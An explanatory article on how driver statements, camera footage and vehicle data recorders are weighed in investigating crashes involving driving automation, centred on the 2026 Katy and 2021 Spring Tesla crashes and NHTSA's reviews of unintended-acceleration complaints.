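# Driver reports, video and vehicle data as evidence in automated driving crashes

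## What drivers, cameras and vehicle recorders each observe

Driving automation is hardware and software that steer a car and control its speed for sustained periods. When a car with such a system crashes, investigators must determine whether the person, the system or both were driving. Their evidence comes from the driver's report, camera footage and data logged by the vehicle's electronics. In the United States, the main official bodies that examine this evidence are the police, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The NTSB investigates selected crashes and issues a formal finding of probable cause, while NHTSA regulates vehicle safety.

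Investigations often start with a driver who says the car was driving itself. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman in her home. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police he had the self-driving software on. Security camera footage showed the car's path, which was consistent with either human driving or a software fault. The car's electronic data indicated that he had engaged the system and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). If so, his statement was accurate but left out that he had pressed the accelerator.

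### Automation levels, and three states of control

The engineering standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A Level 2 (partial automation) system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road for hazards and takes over when the system fails. Ford's BlueCruise and, despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are both Level 2. A system at Levels 3 to 5 is called an automated driving system (ADS). It performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, in some vehicles with nobody at the wheel.

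The level of automation changes what the evidence can prove. In a Level 2 car, the driver stays responsible throughout, so a log entry showing that the system was on does not prove who failed. In an ADS vehicle with an empty driver's seat, there is no driver report. NHTSA notes that some companies have labelled Level 2 systems as ADS in their crash reports, and vice versa.

A system can also be engaged, overridden or disengaged. An engaged system is on. An overridden system is on, but the driver's input prevails, as when someone presses the accelerator with cruise control running. A disengaged system is off. Press coverage of the Katy crash confused the last two. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the driver "manually overrode self-driving", in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Transport Topics (2026) reported the same post as a statement that the system wasn't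 engaged, and Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* said that pressing the pedal disabled it. The distinction matters because a system may still be steering after the driver overrides its speed control, and investigators then need to find out how it steered.

Official statistics use "engaged" even more loosely. The data dictionary in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), which defines the fields in the national file of automation crashes, counts a system as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. At 70 mph, a car travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds. The file therefore lists the system as engaged even if the driver switched it off 20 seconds before impact.

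### Driver reports

A driver report is any account the driver gives of a crash, and one driver may give several. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise hit a stationary car on a San Antonio highway, killing the driver of that car. A police officer interviewed the Mach-E's driver at the scene and recorded the interview on a body camera. Ford learned of the crash from the driver's later post on an online forum, and its staff spoke to him about two weeks after the crash. He declined an NTSB interview through his attorney. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) therefore relies on the police interview and Ford's notes for his account.

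What drivers say about a crash depends on who asks and when. At the roadside, the driver's memory is fresh, but the driver may be in shock, hurt or drunk. The driver in a second fatal BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia eight days later, had been drinking and told state police that she was unaware of what had occurred. After two weeks, a driver has had time to think about blame and can be facing serious charges. Covering Katy reported that prosecutors charged the Katy driver with manslaughter twelve days after the crash. A driver in that position has a reason to say the car was in control, and also a reason to stop talking. Complaints to a manufacturer or regulator come from people who chose to write in, often after forming a theory about the car. Answering a survey carries less legal risk, but the survey may reach people long after the drive it asks about.

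Even honest witnesses with no stake in the outcome remember short intervals poorly. A motorist who had swerved around the stopped car in San Antonio watched the collision in her mirror. In a single interview, she put the time between her lane change and the impact at anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds.

A sincere driver could also easily misreport which mode the car was in. The Philadelphia driver said her car was in "auto drive", a phrase that matches none of the modes the NTSB describes for the Mach-E. Those modes are adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed, BlueCruise with hands on the wheel, and hands-free BlueCruise. An icon on the instrument panel distinguishes the two BlueCruise modes, and the car automatically switches from hands-free to hands-required if the driver accelerates past 80 mph. The San Antonio car switched among manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise several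 times on the crash trip.

Drivers can explain why they did something, which recorder data usually can't show. The San Antonio driver told police he was following navigation directions to a charging station. The NTSB could not recover any data from the module behind the car's centre screen, so the explanation for why he kept looking at the screen comes from his account.

### Video

Crash video can come from dashcams that owners fit to film the road ahead, or from security cameras on houses and shops. Police body cameras film the aftermath and record the driver's first words exactly, so later accounts can be checked against them. The automation also has its own cameras, one or more facing the road and often one facing the driver.

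A dashcam or security camera may record continuous footage, but the automation's cameras supply images to the driving software, and the vehicle may save very little of what they capture. Ford's BlueCruise module keeps six forward images, one per second, from 2 seconds before a crash to 3 seconds after, at a resolution of 120 by 160 pixels. At 72 mph, the Ford's speed in the Philadelphia crash, a car travels 105.6 feet between images. In the image from one second before impact, investigators could make out another car in the lane and what appeared to be a person beside it. They could not tell whether that car's tail lights were on or only reflecting the Ford's headlights.

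The camera facing the driver feeds the driver monitoring system (DMS), software that estimates where the driver is looking and issues alerts. Ford keeps one still from this camera, taken 2 seconds before impact. In the San Antonio still, the driver sits upright with his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. He could be falling asleep or blinking. The gaze log for the same few seconds shows his eyes moving back and forth between the centre screen and the windshield, which fits a blink much better.

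Video shows vehicle position, traffic, lighting and the driver's posture well. An analyst can also estimate speed if known landmarks are in view. But few cameras point at the pedals, and a car under automation looks the same from outside as one driven steadily by a person.

### System logs

The most common vehicle recorder is the event data recorder (EDR), which is usually part of the airbag control module. NHTSA does not require EDRs, but it estimates in *Event Data Recorders* (2024) that 99.5 percent of model-year 2021 light vehicles have one. While the car is running, the EDR continuously writes sensor readings to temporary memory, overwriting the oldest. When a trigger occurs, it copies the readings to permanent memory, using power from a capacitor in case the crash has cut off the battery.

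NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2023), the regulation that applies to cars with an EDR, sets the trigger for saving data at a change in speed of 8 km/h (about 5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, or the firing of an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset. Some crashes don't meet either condition, and one commenter on the 2024 rule warned that hitting a pedestrian may not slow the car enough. A car with its ignition off may also save nothing. One of the vehicles struck in Philadelphia, a Toyota Prius, had three events in its recorder, but none was from the crash that destroyed it.

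The required contents are modest:

- speed, accelerator pedal position and brake on or off, twice a second for the 5 seconds before impact;
- delta-V, the change in the vehicle's velocity during the impact, a hundred times a second for up to a quarter of a second;
- whether the driver's belt was fastened, when the front airbags fired, and a count of ignition cycles.

The regulation does not require event data recorders to record steering angle or any data about driving automation, though some manufacturers add the status of cruise control or automatic emergency braking. Its definition of event data excludes audio and video. If an airbag fires, the recorder must lock the data against overwriting. After a minor impact that doesn't fire an airbag, a later event may overwrite the data.

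These numbers are less exact than they look. The recorder takes two samples a second over 5 seconds, which gives eleven readings per item, so a driver can press and release the brake between readings without the recorder capturing it. The readings before impact are also not synchronised with the crash data. Under the regulation's tolerance, a value labelled "1 second before" may come from any point between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. The sensor measures the pedal's movement, from which investigators can usually safely infer that the driver's foot was on it. NHTSA's 2024 rule lengthens the window to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, and NHTSA (2026) set the phase-in to begin in September 2028.

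Investigators need other logs for anything about the automation, and each manufacturer designs its own. The NTSB describes the following logs in the two crashed Fords.

| Recorder | What starts a recording | What it keeps | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module (EDR) | A crash-level change in acceleration | 5 s before impact: speed, pedals, steering; delta-V | 5 or 10 per second before impact |
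| DMS module | Airbag module activation, sudden braking by the driver or automatic emergency braking, and only with BlueCruise engaged | 5 s before to 1 s after: gaze zone, pedals, steering; one image of the driver | 5 per second |
| BlueCruise module | Events such as airbag module activation or automatic emergency braking | 2 s before to 3.8 s after: automation status, detected vehicles, warnings; six road images | 5 per second; images 1 per second |
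| Telematic One | Driving on highways that Ford has mapped for hands-free use | Speed, location, BlueCruise status, alerts | 1 per second |
| Telematic Two | A change in the DMS state, such as an alert | Time, speed, eyes on or off the road, alert status | One entry per change |

The last two are telematics, meaning data the car sends wirelessly to the manufacturer. Neither is a crash recorder, and Ford did not design them to transmit whether an airbag deployed. In San Antonio, the Telematic One data stopped five and a half minutes before the impact. The BlueCruise module, which should have covered the final seconds, saved no data about the crash, and the NTSB never established why.

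Each recorder has its own clock, so NTSB staff had to align the telematics timestamps with those in the DMS module to determine when an alert occurred relative to the Philadelphia impact. That crash happened at 3:20 a.m. according to the police report and at 3:16 a.m. according to the car's data.

Interpreting a log entry also requires knowing what its fields mean. When Ford's BlueCruise module detects no vehicle ahead, it fills in "Moving" as the default vehicle type, so a reader without the documentation might conclude that a moving car was in front. The module also records that the system requested a collision warning, but not whether the car delivered one.

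### Five questions about cause

"What caused the crash?" is too broad a question for any of these sources to answer, and the NTSB's findings of probable cause often name several factors. It can be split into five narrower questions: who or what was controlling the vehicle, what inputs were made, what the system detected, what the driver attended to, and why any of this happened. The table shows which sources provide direct evidence on each question and which support only an inference.

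| Question | Driver report | Video | System log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what was controlling the vehicle? | Inference, from the display and the feel of the car | Inference, unless the instrument display is in frame | Direct, if the maker logs automation status |
| What inputs were made? | Direct, but from memory | Mostly inference, from motion and brake lights | Direct for pedals; for steering if logged |
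| What did the system detect? | Inference, from alerts and braking | Inference; shows what was there to detect | Direct, if the automation module saved it |
| What did the driver attend to? | Direct, but from memory | Inference, from eyes and posture | Inference, from estimated gaze |
| Why? | Direct for the driver's own intentions, if truthful | Inference | Inference |

The DMS has a low rating in the attention row because it estimates only where the driver's eyes point, even though it is meant to measure attention. The NTSB found that Ford's version could not tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight.

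Why the driver or the software acted as it did is the hardest thing to establish. A log can show that the accelerator was held to the floor, but investigators need other evidence, such as medical findings or the driver's own account, to determine whether the driver meant to accelerate, mistook the accelerator for the brake or lost consciousness. Similarly, a log entry showing that the software failed to detect a stopped car doesn't explain what in the design caused the failure.

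### Who holds each record, and who can read it

In practice, a driver's statement belongs to whoever recorded it. Video belongs to the camera's owner, which may be a neighbour, a police department or the car company.

EDR data have the clearest rules. Under a 2015 federal law, they belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others may retrieve them with consent, under a court or administrative order, or for safety research that does not identify anyone. The regulation also requires each manufacturer to make sure a tool for reading its EDRs is on sale. Police in both San Antonio and Philadelphia removed the Ford's airbag module and read it themselves.

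Investigators could get no further without Ford's help. Ford read the DMS module with a tool that is not commercially available and worked with the system's supplier to decrypt the data. Ford also had to decode the BlueCruise module, and the telematics were already on its servers. The NTSB concluded that without the company's help, neither its own investigators nor the police could even have determined whether BlueCruise was on. The one log that police can read unaided therefore doesn't show whether the automation was on, which is the first of the five questions and the one a driver raises by saying that the car was driving itself.

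Manufacturers with good telematics can also examine crash data before investigators do. Covering Katy reported that Tesla published its findings on the Katy crash four days after it happened, when Elluswamy said the car was traveling at 73 mph and the accelerator was still pressed after the impact. The NTSB's preliminary report, released 26 days after the crash, supported Tesla's account of the pedal and put the speed above 70 mph, but Tesla had chosen which readings to release. Ford, by contrast, didn't learn of the Philadelphia crash until a month afterwards, when a state police officer asked the NTSB whether it had any experience with BlueCruise and the NTSB called Ford.

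## Two Texas crashes in which the recorder contradicted people's accounts

The 2026 crash in Katy and an earlier one in Spring, another Houston suburb, both became known as crashes in which nobody had been driving. In each, the car's recorded data indicated that someone had pressed the accelerator. The NTSB has finished investigating the Spring crash, but its Katy investigation is still open. The Katy data contradict less of the driver's account than much of the coverage suggested.

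### The driver's account in Katy

The Katy crash killed Martha Avila, 76, in the front room of her family's home on the evening of June 19, 2026. The driver was making deliveries for the food-delivery app DoorDash. He told police he was using Full Self-Driving, but told paramedics the car was on "Autopilot", Tesla's name for a more limited system, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). He also said he had changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out".

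His accounts of what he remembered don't quite agree. According to court documents described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), the last thing he remembered was operating the car on Highway 6. KPRC (2026), which reported in detail on the investigators' affidavit supporting the charge, wrote that he remembered changing the music, looking at the navigation screen and then the crash.

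The Highway 6 version is hard to reconcile with the video. At around 8:02 p.m., a camera filmed him finishing what appeared to be his last delivery. He looked alert, walked normally and got back into the car. The NTSB puts the crash at about 8:03. If Highway 6 was his last memory, he had forgotten a stop he made while awake. A crash can erase memory of the minutes before it, though deputies who spoke to him in hospital described him as alert and coherent.

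He did not claim in any of these accounts that the car sped up by itself. He said that the system was on and that he lost consciousness, and the car's data bear on each claim differently.

### What the cameras and the car recorded

The NTSB's preliminary report uses the security footage only to describe how the car went straight on at a junction where traffic has to turn right, crossed a driveway and went into the house. The affidavit draws on much more evidence, which investigators downloaded with the driver's consent: the airbag control module, dashcam and exterior video, and data on steering, braking, accelerator and speed. The table combines what KPRC, ABC7 Chicago and Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* reported about the affidavit and other court records.

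| Moment | What investigators reported | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| About 8:02 p.m. | The driver finishes a delivery and returns to the car | Video |
| Stop sign | The car slows almost to a stop; the driver presses the accelerator and it rolls through | Dashcam, pedal data |
| Approach to Park Brush Lane | The left turn signal comes on and the steering wheel starts to turn left | Video, steering data |
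| Same junction | The accelerator goes down, the wheel turns right and the car misses the turn | Pedal and steering data |
| Last seconds | The pedal reaches 100 percent and the car reaches 73 mph on a 30 mph street | Pedal and speed data |
| About 8:03 p.m. | The car hits a curb, leaves the ground and enters the house | Security video |

Investigators also reported that the driver didn't brake in the final minute. The EDR is only required to cover 5 seconds, so this finding must come from other logs in the car. The investigators found no stuck accelerator, no floor mat in the way and no mechanical fault.

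News outlets interpreted the court records differently on how the driver pressed the pedal. Fox 26 Houston wrote that the pedal reached 100 percent within six seconds, and KPRC wrote that the driver steadily increased the pressure. *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*, from the electric-car trade site Electrek, reports that the pedal went to the floor for about six seconds. A gradual press and a sudden one would suggest different things about the driver. Second-by-second pedal readings would show which it was, but the NTSB's preliminary report gives only the peak.

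### Engaged and overridden

The NTSB report states that "at the time of the crash, the driver had engaged" Full Self-Driving, and that before the crash he "manually overrode" it. An overridden system is still engaged, so he could have been right that self-driving was on, though press coverage mostly treated the pedal data as proof that his statement was false. The data do contradict the conclusion many people drew from his statement, that the software had set the speed of 73 mph on a residential street.

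The NTSB report mentions the accelerator and the speed but not the steering wheel, so its findings don't establish who was steering. Condon's *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (2026), the Associated Press story on the report, ran in Fortune under a headline that also stated that a human had been steering the car.

Pressing the accelerator may not stop a Tesla from steering itself. *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026), a post on Marquette University Law School's faculty blog, cites trial evidence from *Benavides*, a lawsuit over an earlier fatal crash. The car in that crash was running Autopilot, and the driver's foot on the accelerator overrode the cruise control but left automatic steering, emergency braking and collision warnings active. The post's author wasn't certain that Full Self-Driving responds in the same way, but thought the word "overridden"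 was probably at least somewhat misleading. Electrek says more definitely that the driver takes over the speed while the software keeps steering and navigating.

If Electrek is right, the most important moment in the Katy data is when the steering wheel stopped turning left and began turning right. The driver may have turned it himself and cancelled the manoeuvre, as Electrek interprets the evidence, or the software may have aborted the left turn because the car was suddenly going too fast to make it. A log of the wheel's angle can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the angle is the same whoever moves the wheel. Investigators would need a measurement of the force from the driver's hands or a log of the software's steering commands. The press accounts of the court records describe only the wheel's movement.

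The public record also includes little about what the system did as the car headed toward the house. It may have warned the driver, tried to brake or failed to recognise that the road was ending. Avila's family alleges in a lawsuit against Tesla and the driver that the system failed to recognise the end of the road. A pedal reading of 100 percent doesn't resolve that allegation, because it shows how far the driver pressed the pedal and the family's complaint is about what the car should have done in response.

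### Why the driver pressed the pedal

Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, alleging that he acted recklessly but not that he meant to hit the house. Their evidence includes Google searches from May, such as "Tesla fsd too timid". According to TechSpot, the affidavit also says he pressed the accelerator several times in the neighbourhood to go faster than the system's default speed. This is decent evidence of impatience, which explains what happened at the stop sign well but the last few seconds less well. An impatient delivery driver would want to get round the corner sooner, but he missed his turn and kept accelerating toward a house.

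Electrek argues that he pressed the wrong pedal in a panic. It suggests that he was holding his foot over the accelerator to hurry the car through empty junctions, and pushed down when something went wrong. That would explain why he didn't brake and why the pressure on the accelerator rose, since a driver who thinks he is braking will push harder when the car doesn't slow. It also fits Tesla's claim that the accelerator was still down after the impact. But this is a trade journalist's reconstruction, and a recorder can't show which pedal the driver thought he was pressing.

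The driver says he passed out. Medical tests found no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, he had no alcohol or common street drugs in his system, and he denied having felt dizzy or ill. Those findings make a medical emergency less likely, but they don't rule out a simple faint or a moment of sleep, which can leave no signs for a hospital to detect. If he turned the wheel to the right himself, he was conscious when the acceleration began, but if the software turned it, he could already have been slumped with his foot on the pedal.

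Of these explanations, a pedal error fits the final seconds best, but not by enough to rule out the other two. Footage of the driver's face or feet would help a great deal, but KPRC's list of the downloaded material doesn't mention any. All three explanations also assume that the pedal really moved. Drivers in older disputes over unintended acceleration have challenged that assumption, arguing that a recorder can log a false pedal signal.

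### Tesla's early release of the data

Tesla gave its version long before any investigator did. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that the story made no sense because Full Self-Driving "drives slowly through neighborhood streets". Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, replied with the log findings. Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026) reproduces his reply, dated June 22, which was three days after the crash (Covering Katy counted four) and more than three weeks before the NTSB's preliminary report of July 15. NHTSA opened its own investigation also on June 22.

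Transport Topics pointed out at the time that Elluswamy had offered no evidence. The NTSB has since confirmed what he said about the pedal and the speed, so the larger problem is that he left out the left turn the car had begun, the movement of the steering wheel, and any warnings or braking by the system. All of these bear on Tesla's share of the responsibility. The public learned about the turn from court records more than a week later, when many readers had already decided who was to blame.

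Covering Katy News described the NTSB as having independently confirmed Tesla's account. That is true in the limited sense that the agency cites data recovered from the car and did not just repeat a social media post. But Tesla's figures and the NTSB's both come from measurements by the same car's electronics, and Tesla is a party to the NTSB's investigation. The sheriff's office also said that Tesla had given it data indicating an override. The speed can be checked against the security video, but none of the evidence made public so far provides a comparable outside check on the pedal reading.

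Tesla, one of the defendants, could describe the evidence in public while the family's lawyers were still waiting to request it. Avila's daughter and son-in-law sued on June 23. The next day their lawyer, Ryan Zehl, said in ABC News's *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode* (2026) that Tesla has a system called a collision snapshot, which sends data to its servers in significant crashes. "We would like to see it. We don't have it," he said. After the arrest, his firm told Fox 26 Houston that it still intended to obtain the snapshot and analyse it for itself.

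Three sets of proceedings will test the data further:

- In the criminal case, the driver faces one count of manslaughter, which carries two to twenty years in prison in Texas. In mid-July he was in jail with bond set at $150,000, and Covering Katy News gave his next court date as August 10. The Marquette post's author knew of only one earlier prosecution of a driver for a crash involving misuse of driving automation.
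- The civil suit, in Harris County's 61st District Court, accuses both Tesla and the driver of negligence, and Tesla of deceptive marketing. The family wants more than $1 million, plus punitive damages, Covering Katy News reported.
- The NTSB told Bloomberg News that it would examine the driver's engagement and performance and the performance of the automation, and that a final report would take 12 to 24 months. That means mid-2027 at the earliest. NHTSA's special crash investigation is separate.

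### The empty driver's seat in Spring

On the night of April 17, 2021, a Tesla Model S ran off a residential road in Spring, hit a tree and caught fire, and both men inside died. CBS News reported that first responders found one in the back seat and the other in the front passenger seat. Shepardson and Jin of Reuters reported that local police soon said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat. The crash drew wide coverage as a possible failure of Autopilot.

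The first evidence against this was footage from the owner's home security cameras, which the NTSB (2021) described about three weeks after the crash. It showed the owner getting into the driver's seat and his passenger getting in beside him. The car pulled slowly into the road, then accelerated out of view. The cameras didn't film the crash, so the owner could in principle have changed seats on the way. But the whole trip was about 550 feet. A car that accelerates evenly from a standstill to 67 mph, the top speed that investigators later recovered, covers that distance in about 11 seconds, which leaves very little time to climb into the back while the car is gaining speed.

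The recorder data took longer to obtain because the fire had destroyed the storage device inside the centre console and damaged the restraint control module, which contained the EDR. According to an account quoted by Electrek, the NTSB's laboratory repaired the recorder and downloaded its data with help from the module's manufacturer. The data showed that both front seats were occupied and both belts were buckled at the time of the crash. The driver had been pressing the accelerator, at times as far as 98.8 percent.

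A seat sensor and a belt switch can't identify a person, and people sometimes buckle a belt across an empty seat. The steering wheel was evidence that didn't depend on the car's electronics. The NTSB (2021) concluded in October that an impact had bent its rim. According to Fortune's (2023) summary, the agency eventually explained that the driver hit the front airbag hard enough to deform the wheel and then apparently moved to the back seat. No camera or sensor recorded that move. Investigators inferred it because it was the only simple way to explain why the driver was in the front before the crash and the body was in the back after it.

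The EDR couldn't show whether Autopilot had been on, so the NTSB tested another car of the same kind on the same road. Autopilot needs both its cruise control and its automatic steering, called Autosteer, and Autosteer wasn't available there. The cruise control worked, but it would take the car only to about 30 mph and accelerated more gently than the crashed car's EDR had recorded, according to the final report's findings quoted by Electrek. Investigators concluded that the cruise control had been off as well. This method is useful when a status log is missing, because investigators can check whether the recorded motion is within what the system can do at that location.

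The NTSB's final report, *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, came out in February 2023, almost two years after the crash. It gives the probable cause as the driver's excessive speed and failure to control the car, due to alcohol intoxication combined with the effects of two sedating antihistamines. The video and the EDR had established who was driving and how fast, and toxicology tests explained why he drove that way. The equivalent tests in the Katy crash were negative, which is largely why the same kind of pedal data explains less there.

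### A driver's memory and a responder's inference

The mistaken accounts of these two crashes came from people in very different situations. The Katy driver had taken part in the events he described, had a stake in how others understood them, and said he was unconscious for the part that mattered most. The responders in Spring had no obvious stake and no gap in their memory, and as far as anyone has shown, they reported the positions of the bodies correctly.

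They wrongly inferred the state of the car before the impact from the scene after the fire. A more honest or attentive witness would have made the same mistake, because the error was in the reasoning, not the observation. In Katy, people made a similar mistake with the driver's account. The driver said that self-driving was on, which the NTSB's wording supports, and others took this to mean that the car had driven itself into the house.

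Investigators can correct an error like the one in Spring by looking for evidence from before the impact. There, the home video, the EDR, the bent steering wheel and the road test all supported the same finding, so it didn't depend on any one of them. An error like the one in Katy is harder to correct because the driver is the only witness to what he intended. If he did lose consciousness, even a truthful account from him won't include the reason his foot was on the pedal.

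## Unintended acceleration complaints checked against recorders

Long before driving automation, drivers reported that their cars surged forward while they were braking or waiting. Regulators call this sudden unintended acceleration. A pedal reading was the only evidence about the driver's foot in the Katy crash, and such readings are also central to these complaints. Most of the complaints involve no automation, but there are enough for investigators to compare drivers' accounts with recorder data across many crashes.

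### NHTSA's Toyota inspections

Complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas rose in the years before 2010. In these cars, sensors on the accelerator pedal send a signal to a computer, which opens the throttle, so a fault in the electronics could in principle open it without the driver pressing the pedal. From March to August 2010, NHTSA inspected vehicles in the field and read their recorders. It published the results in *Toyota Pre-Crash EDR Field Inspections* (NHTSA, 2011). It also commissioned NASA to examine the electronics.

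In its table of cases, NHTSA set what the driver had meant to do beside what the EDR recorded for the brake and accelerator. Three of the cases show how differently that comparison can turn out:

- The driver of a 2007 RAV4 meant to brake at 44 mph and hit stopped vehicles. The EDR recorded late braking and no accelerator use, which looks like an ordinary rear-end crash.
- In another car, travelling at 63 mph, the EDR recorded sustained pressure on the accelerator and no braking. NHTSA listed the driver's intention as unknown, so there was no account to compare with the data.
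- The driver of a 2007 Lexus ES350 was trying to release the accelerator while approaching a highway exit at 57 mph. The EDR recorded both pedals held down. The car went down the ramp, across an intersection and off the road.

The Lexus data support the driver's account. A floor mat or a jammed part can hold the accelerator down after the driver's foot has left it, which NHTSA's table categorizes as pedal entrapment. So even an accurate accelerator reading doesn't always mean the driver is pressing the pedal.

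NASA examined the electronics in *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), and its engineers found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause the dangerous high-speed incidents, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2011). That left trapped and sticking pedals as the known defects. The EDR readings and crash investigations also pointed to drivers pressing the wrong pedal, and NHTSA began research into whether better pedal placement and design would reduce this error.

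The research firm Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to work out how the two agencies reached their conclusions. The objection is fair, because the reliability of a negative finding depends on how well the search was done.

A Corolla owner later petitioned NHTSA, arguing that EDR data from his wife's crash supported her account that the car accelerated after she braked. NHTSA disagreed and declined to investigate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NHTSA Says It Won't Probe Toyota Corolla for Surging Allegation*.

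### The first Tesla petition

In December 2019, Brian Sparks, an investor betting against Tesla's shares, asked NHTSA to recall every Model S, Model X and Model 3. He eventually cited 232 complaints, 203 of them about crashes, and argued that so many must indicate a serious fault. NHTSA staff added 14 crashes to his list and reviewed all 217. The agency refused the request for reasons it explains in *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021).

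NHTSA had recorder data, Tesla's log data or video for 118 of these crashes. For the other 99, or 46 percent, the data were unavailable or NHTSA did not obtain them. The missing crashes could distort the result if they differed from the others. Coverage was similar in the three most common settings, at 54 percent of crashes in parking lots, 57 percent in driveways and 55 percent at traffic lights, but the missing crashes could still differ in some other way.

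NHTSA set aside six of the 217 as unrelated to unintended acceleration. Among the crashes that remained and had data, the pattern was very consistent:

- The driver's accelerator reading reached 85 percent or more in 97 percent of crashes.
- The press that led to the peak reading began within two seconds of the collision in 97 percent.
- There was no braking in 90 percent, and braking began less than a second before impact in the other 10 percent.

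NHTSA found no case in which a car accelerated without a matching accelerator reading. It concluded that drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake.

In one of the crashes NHTSA set aside, a Tesla had stopped behind another car at a red light with its adaptive cruise control on, and then moved unexpectedly. NHTSA gives no further explanation, but when automation is engaged, a driver who says "the car moved by itself" may be right. Another crash it set aside was the petitioner's best case, because nobody was in the car. An owner in Lancaster, California, parked on a sloping driveway and got out, and the car moved toward the street. This happened three times in half an hour. The owner believed that the front wheels were receiving power, but the log showed that the car was off and neither motor was producing torque. Fresh snow covered the driveway, and NHTSA concluded that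 the car had most likely slid.

### One driveway crash, four records

NHTSA examined one of the complaints in much more detail. A Model 3 hit the stone front of its owner's house in May 2019, and the agency could compare the driver's account with a log, an EDR report and video.

| Source | The car before the surge | Pedals in the last two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Slowed to a halt, waiting for the garage door to open fully | The car accelerated "suddenly and violently" |
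| Tesla log | Moving at about 5 mph with the wheel turned sharply right | Accelerator from 0 to 88 percent in about a second, then released; brake applied about 0.4 seconds before impact |
| EDR | Speed and steering matched the log | Accelerator matched the log; no brake application |
| Front camera | Never stopped moving; garage doors stayed closed | Not visible, but the car surged briefly in the turn |

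The video is the best evidence against the driver's memory because it doesn't depend on pedal sensors. She remembered stopping, but the video shows that the car never stopped. The log shows that she did brake, as a driver in her position might feel sure she had, but too late to matter. The EDR did not record this braking. NHTSA found no other crash in the group where the log showed the brake on at impact and the EDR did not, and Tesla said it couldn't explain the discrepancy without an original copy of the EDR report.

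The EDR report contained a second error. Tesla's reporting software had reversed the sign of the car's forward acceleration, so the report showed the car slowing down when it was speeding up. In 2020, Ronald Belt, who has written several papers on unintended acceleration, used those figures to propose that a faulty brake light switch had made the brake pedal work like an accelerator. He believed that this explained more than 70 percent of sudden acceleration in Teslas. NHTSA rejected the theory, partly because the speed, motor speed and accelerator readings in the same report all rose while the car was supposedly slowing, a conflict Belt should have noticed. Tesla later corrected the software.

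### How a driver can press the wrong pedal without knowing

Pedal misapplication means pressing one pedal while intending to press the other, or sometimes pressing both. Drivers rarely look at their feet, so they move the right foot by habit from wherever it last was. If they have shifted in the seat or turned to look behind them, the same movement can end on the wrong pedal. The driver accurately remembers deciding to brake and then pressing a pedal, but only infers that it was the brake pedal, and nothing corrects this inference until the car surges.

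A driver who presses the wrong pedal may not realize it even when the car surges, because they can mistake the surge for brake failure and press harder, as Electrek suggested happened in the Katy crash. Almost all of the Tesla crashes in parking lots, driveways and similar places happened within three seconds of the alleged surge, so many were over before the driver could have worked out what was wrong. A driver can therefore truthfully report intending to brake and be wrong about which pedal they pressed. More careful questioning won't help much, because the driver may have no memory of the error.

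NHTSA's figures fit this explanation. Parking lots, driveways and other close-quarters places accounted for 86 percent of the crashes it classed as unintended acceleration, and most of the crashes it reviewed involved steering-wheel angles of 180 degrees or more. About 51 percent happened in the driver's first six months with the car. Unfamiliarity with the controls may explain this last figure, but it is hard to tell without knowing how many Tesla drivers were new to their cars at the time.

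Costas Lakafossis, an accident investigator in Greece, filed a second petition in March 2023. He accepted that drivers press the wrong pedal but blamed Tesla's design for it. Teslas slow down strongly when the driver lifts off the accelerator, because the motors recover energy from the car's motion. Drivers can do most of their slowing with that one pedal, and he argued that this habit makes them more likely to press the accelerator in an emergency. He wanted drivers to have to press the brake before the car completes a stop or shifts into reverse.

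NHTSA (2026) denied this petition as well. It had found few relevant incidents, and in those the vehicle data showed that the cars responded as intended, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026). The small number of incidents is relevant to Lakafossis's argument, but the vehicle data isn't really, since he never claimed that the cars responded incorrectly to the pedal. A recorder can establish that a driver pressed the accelerator, but not whether the layout of the controls made that mistake more likely. NHTSA's better answers, reported in EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect* (2026), were that many manufacturers' electric cars work in the same way and that there was no evidence his proposed fix would have prevented the reported crashes.

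### Whether a recorder can log a false pedal press

All of these findings rely on the pedal reading. Critics object that the recorder saves a value produced by the car's electronics and doesn't directly measure what the driver's foot did. If a fault creates a false accelerator signal before the reading reaches the recorder, the motor will respond to that signal and the recorder will save it as driver input, so the data will look exactly like pedal misapplication.

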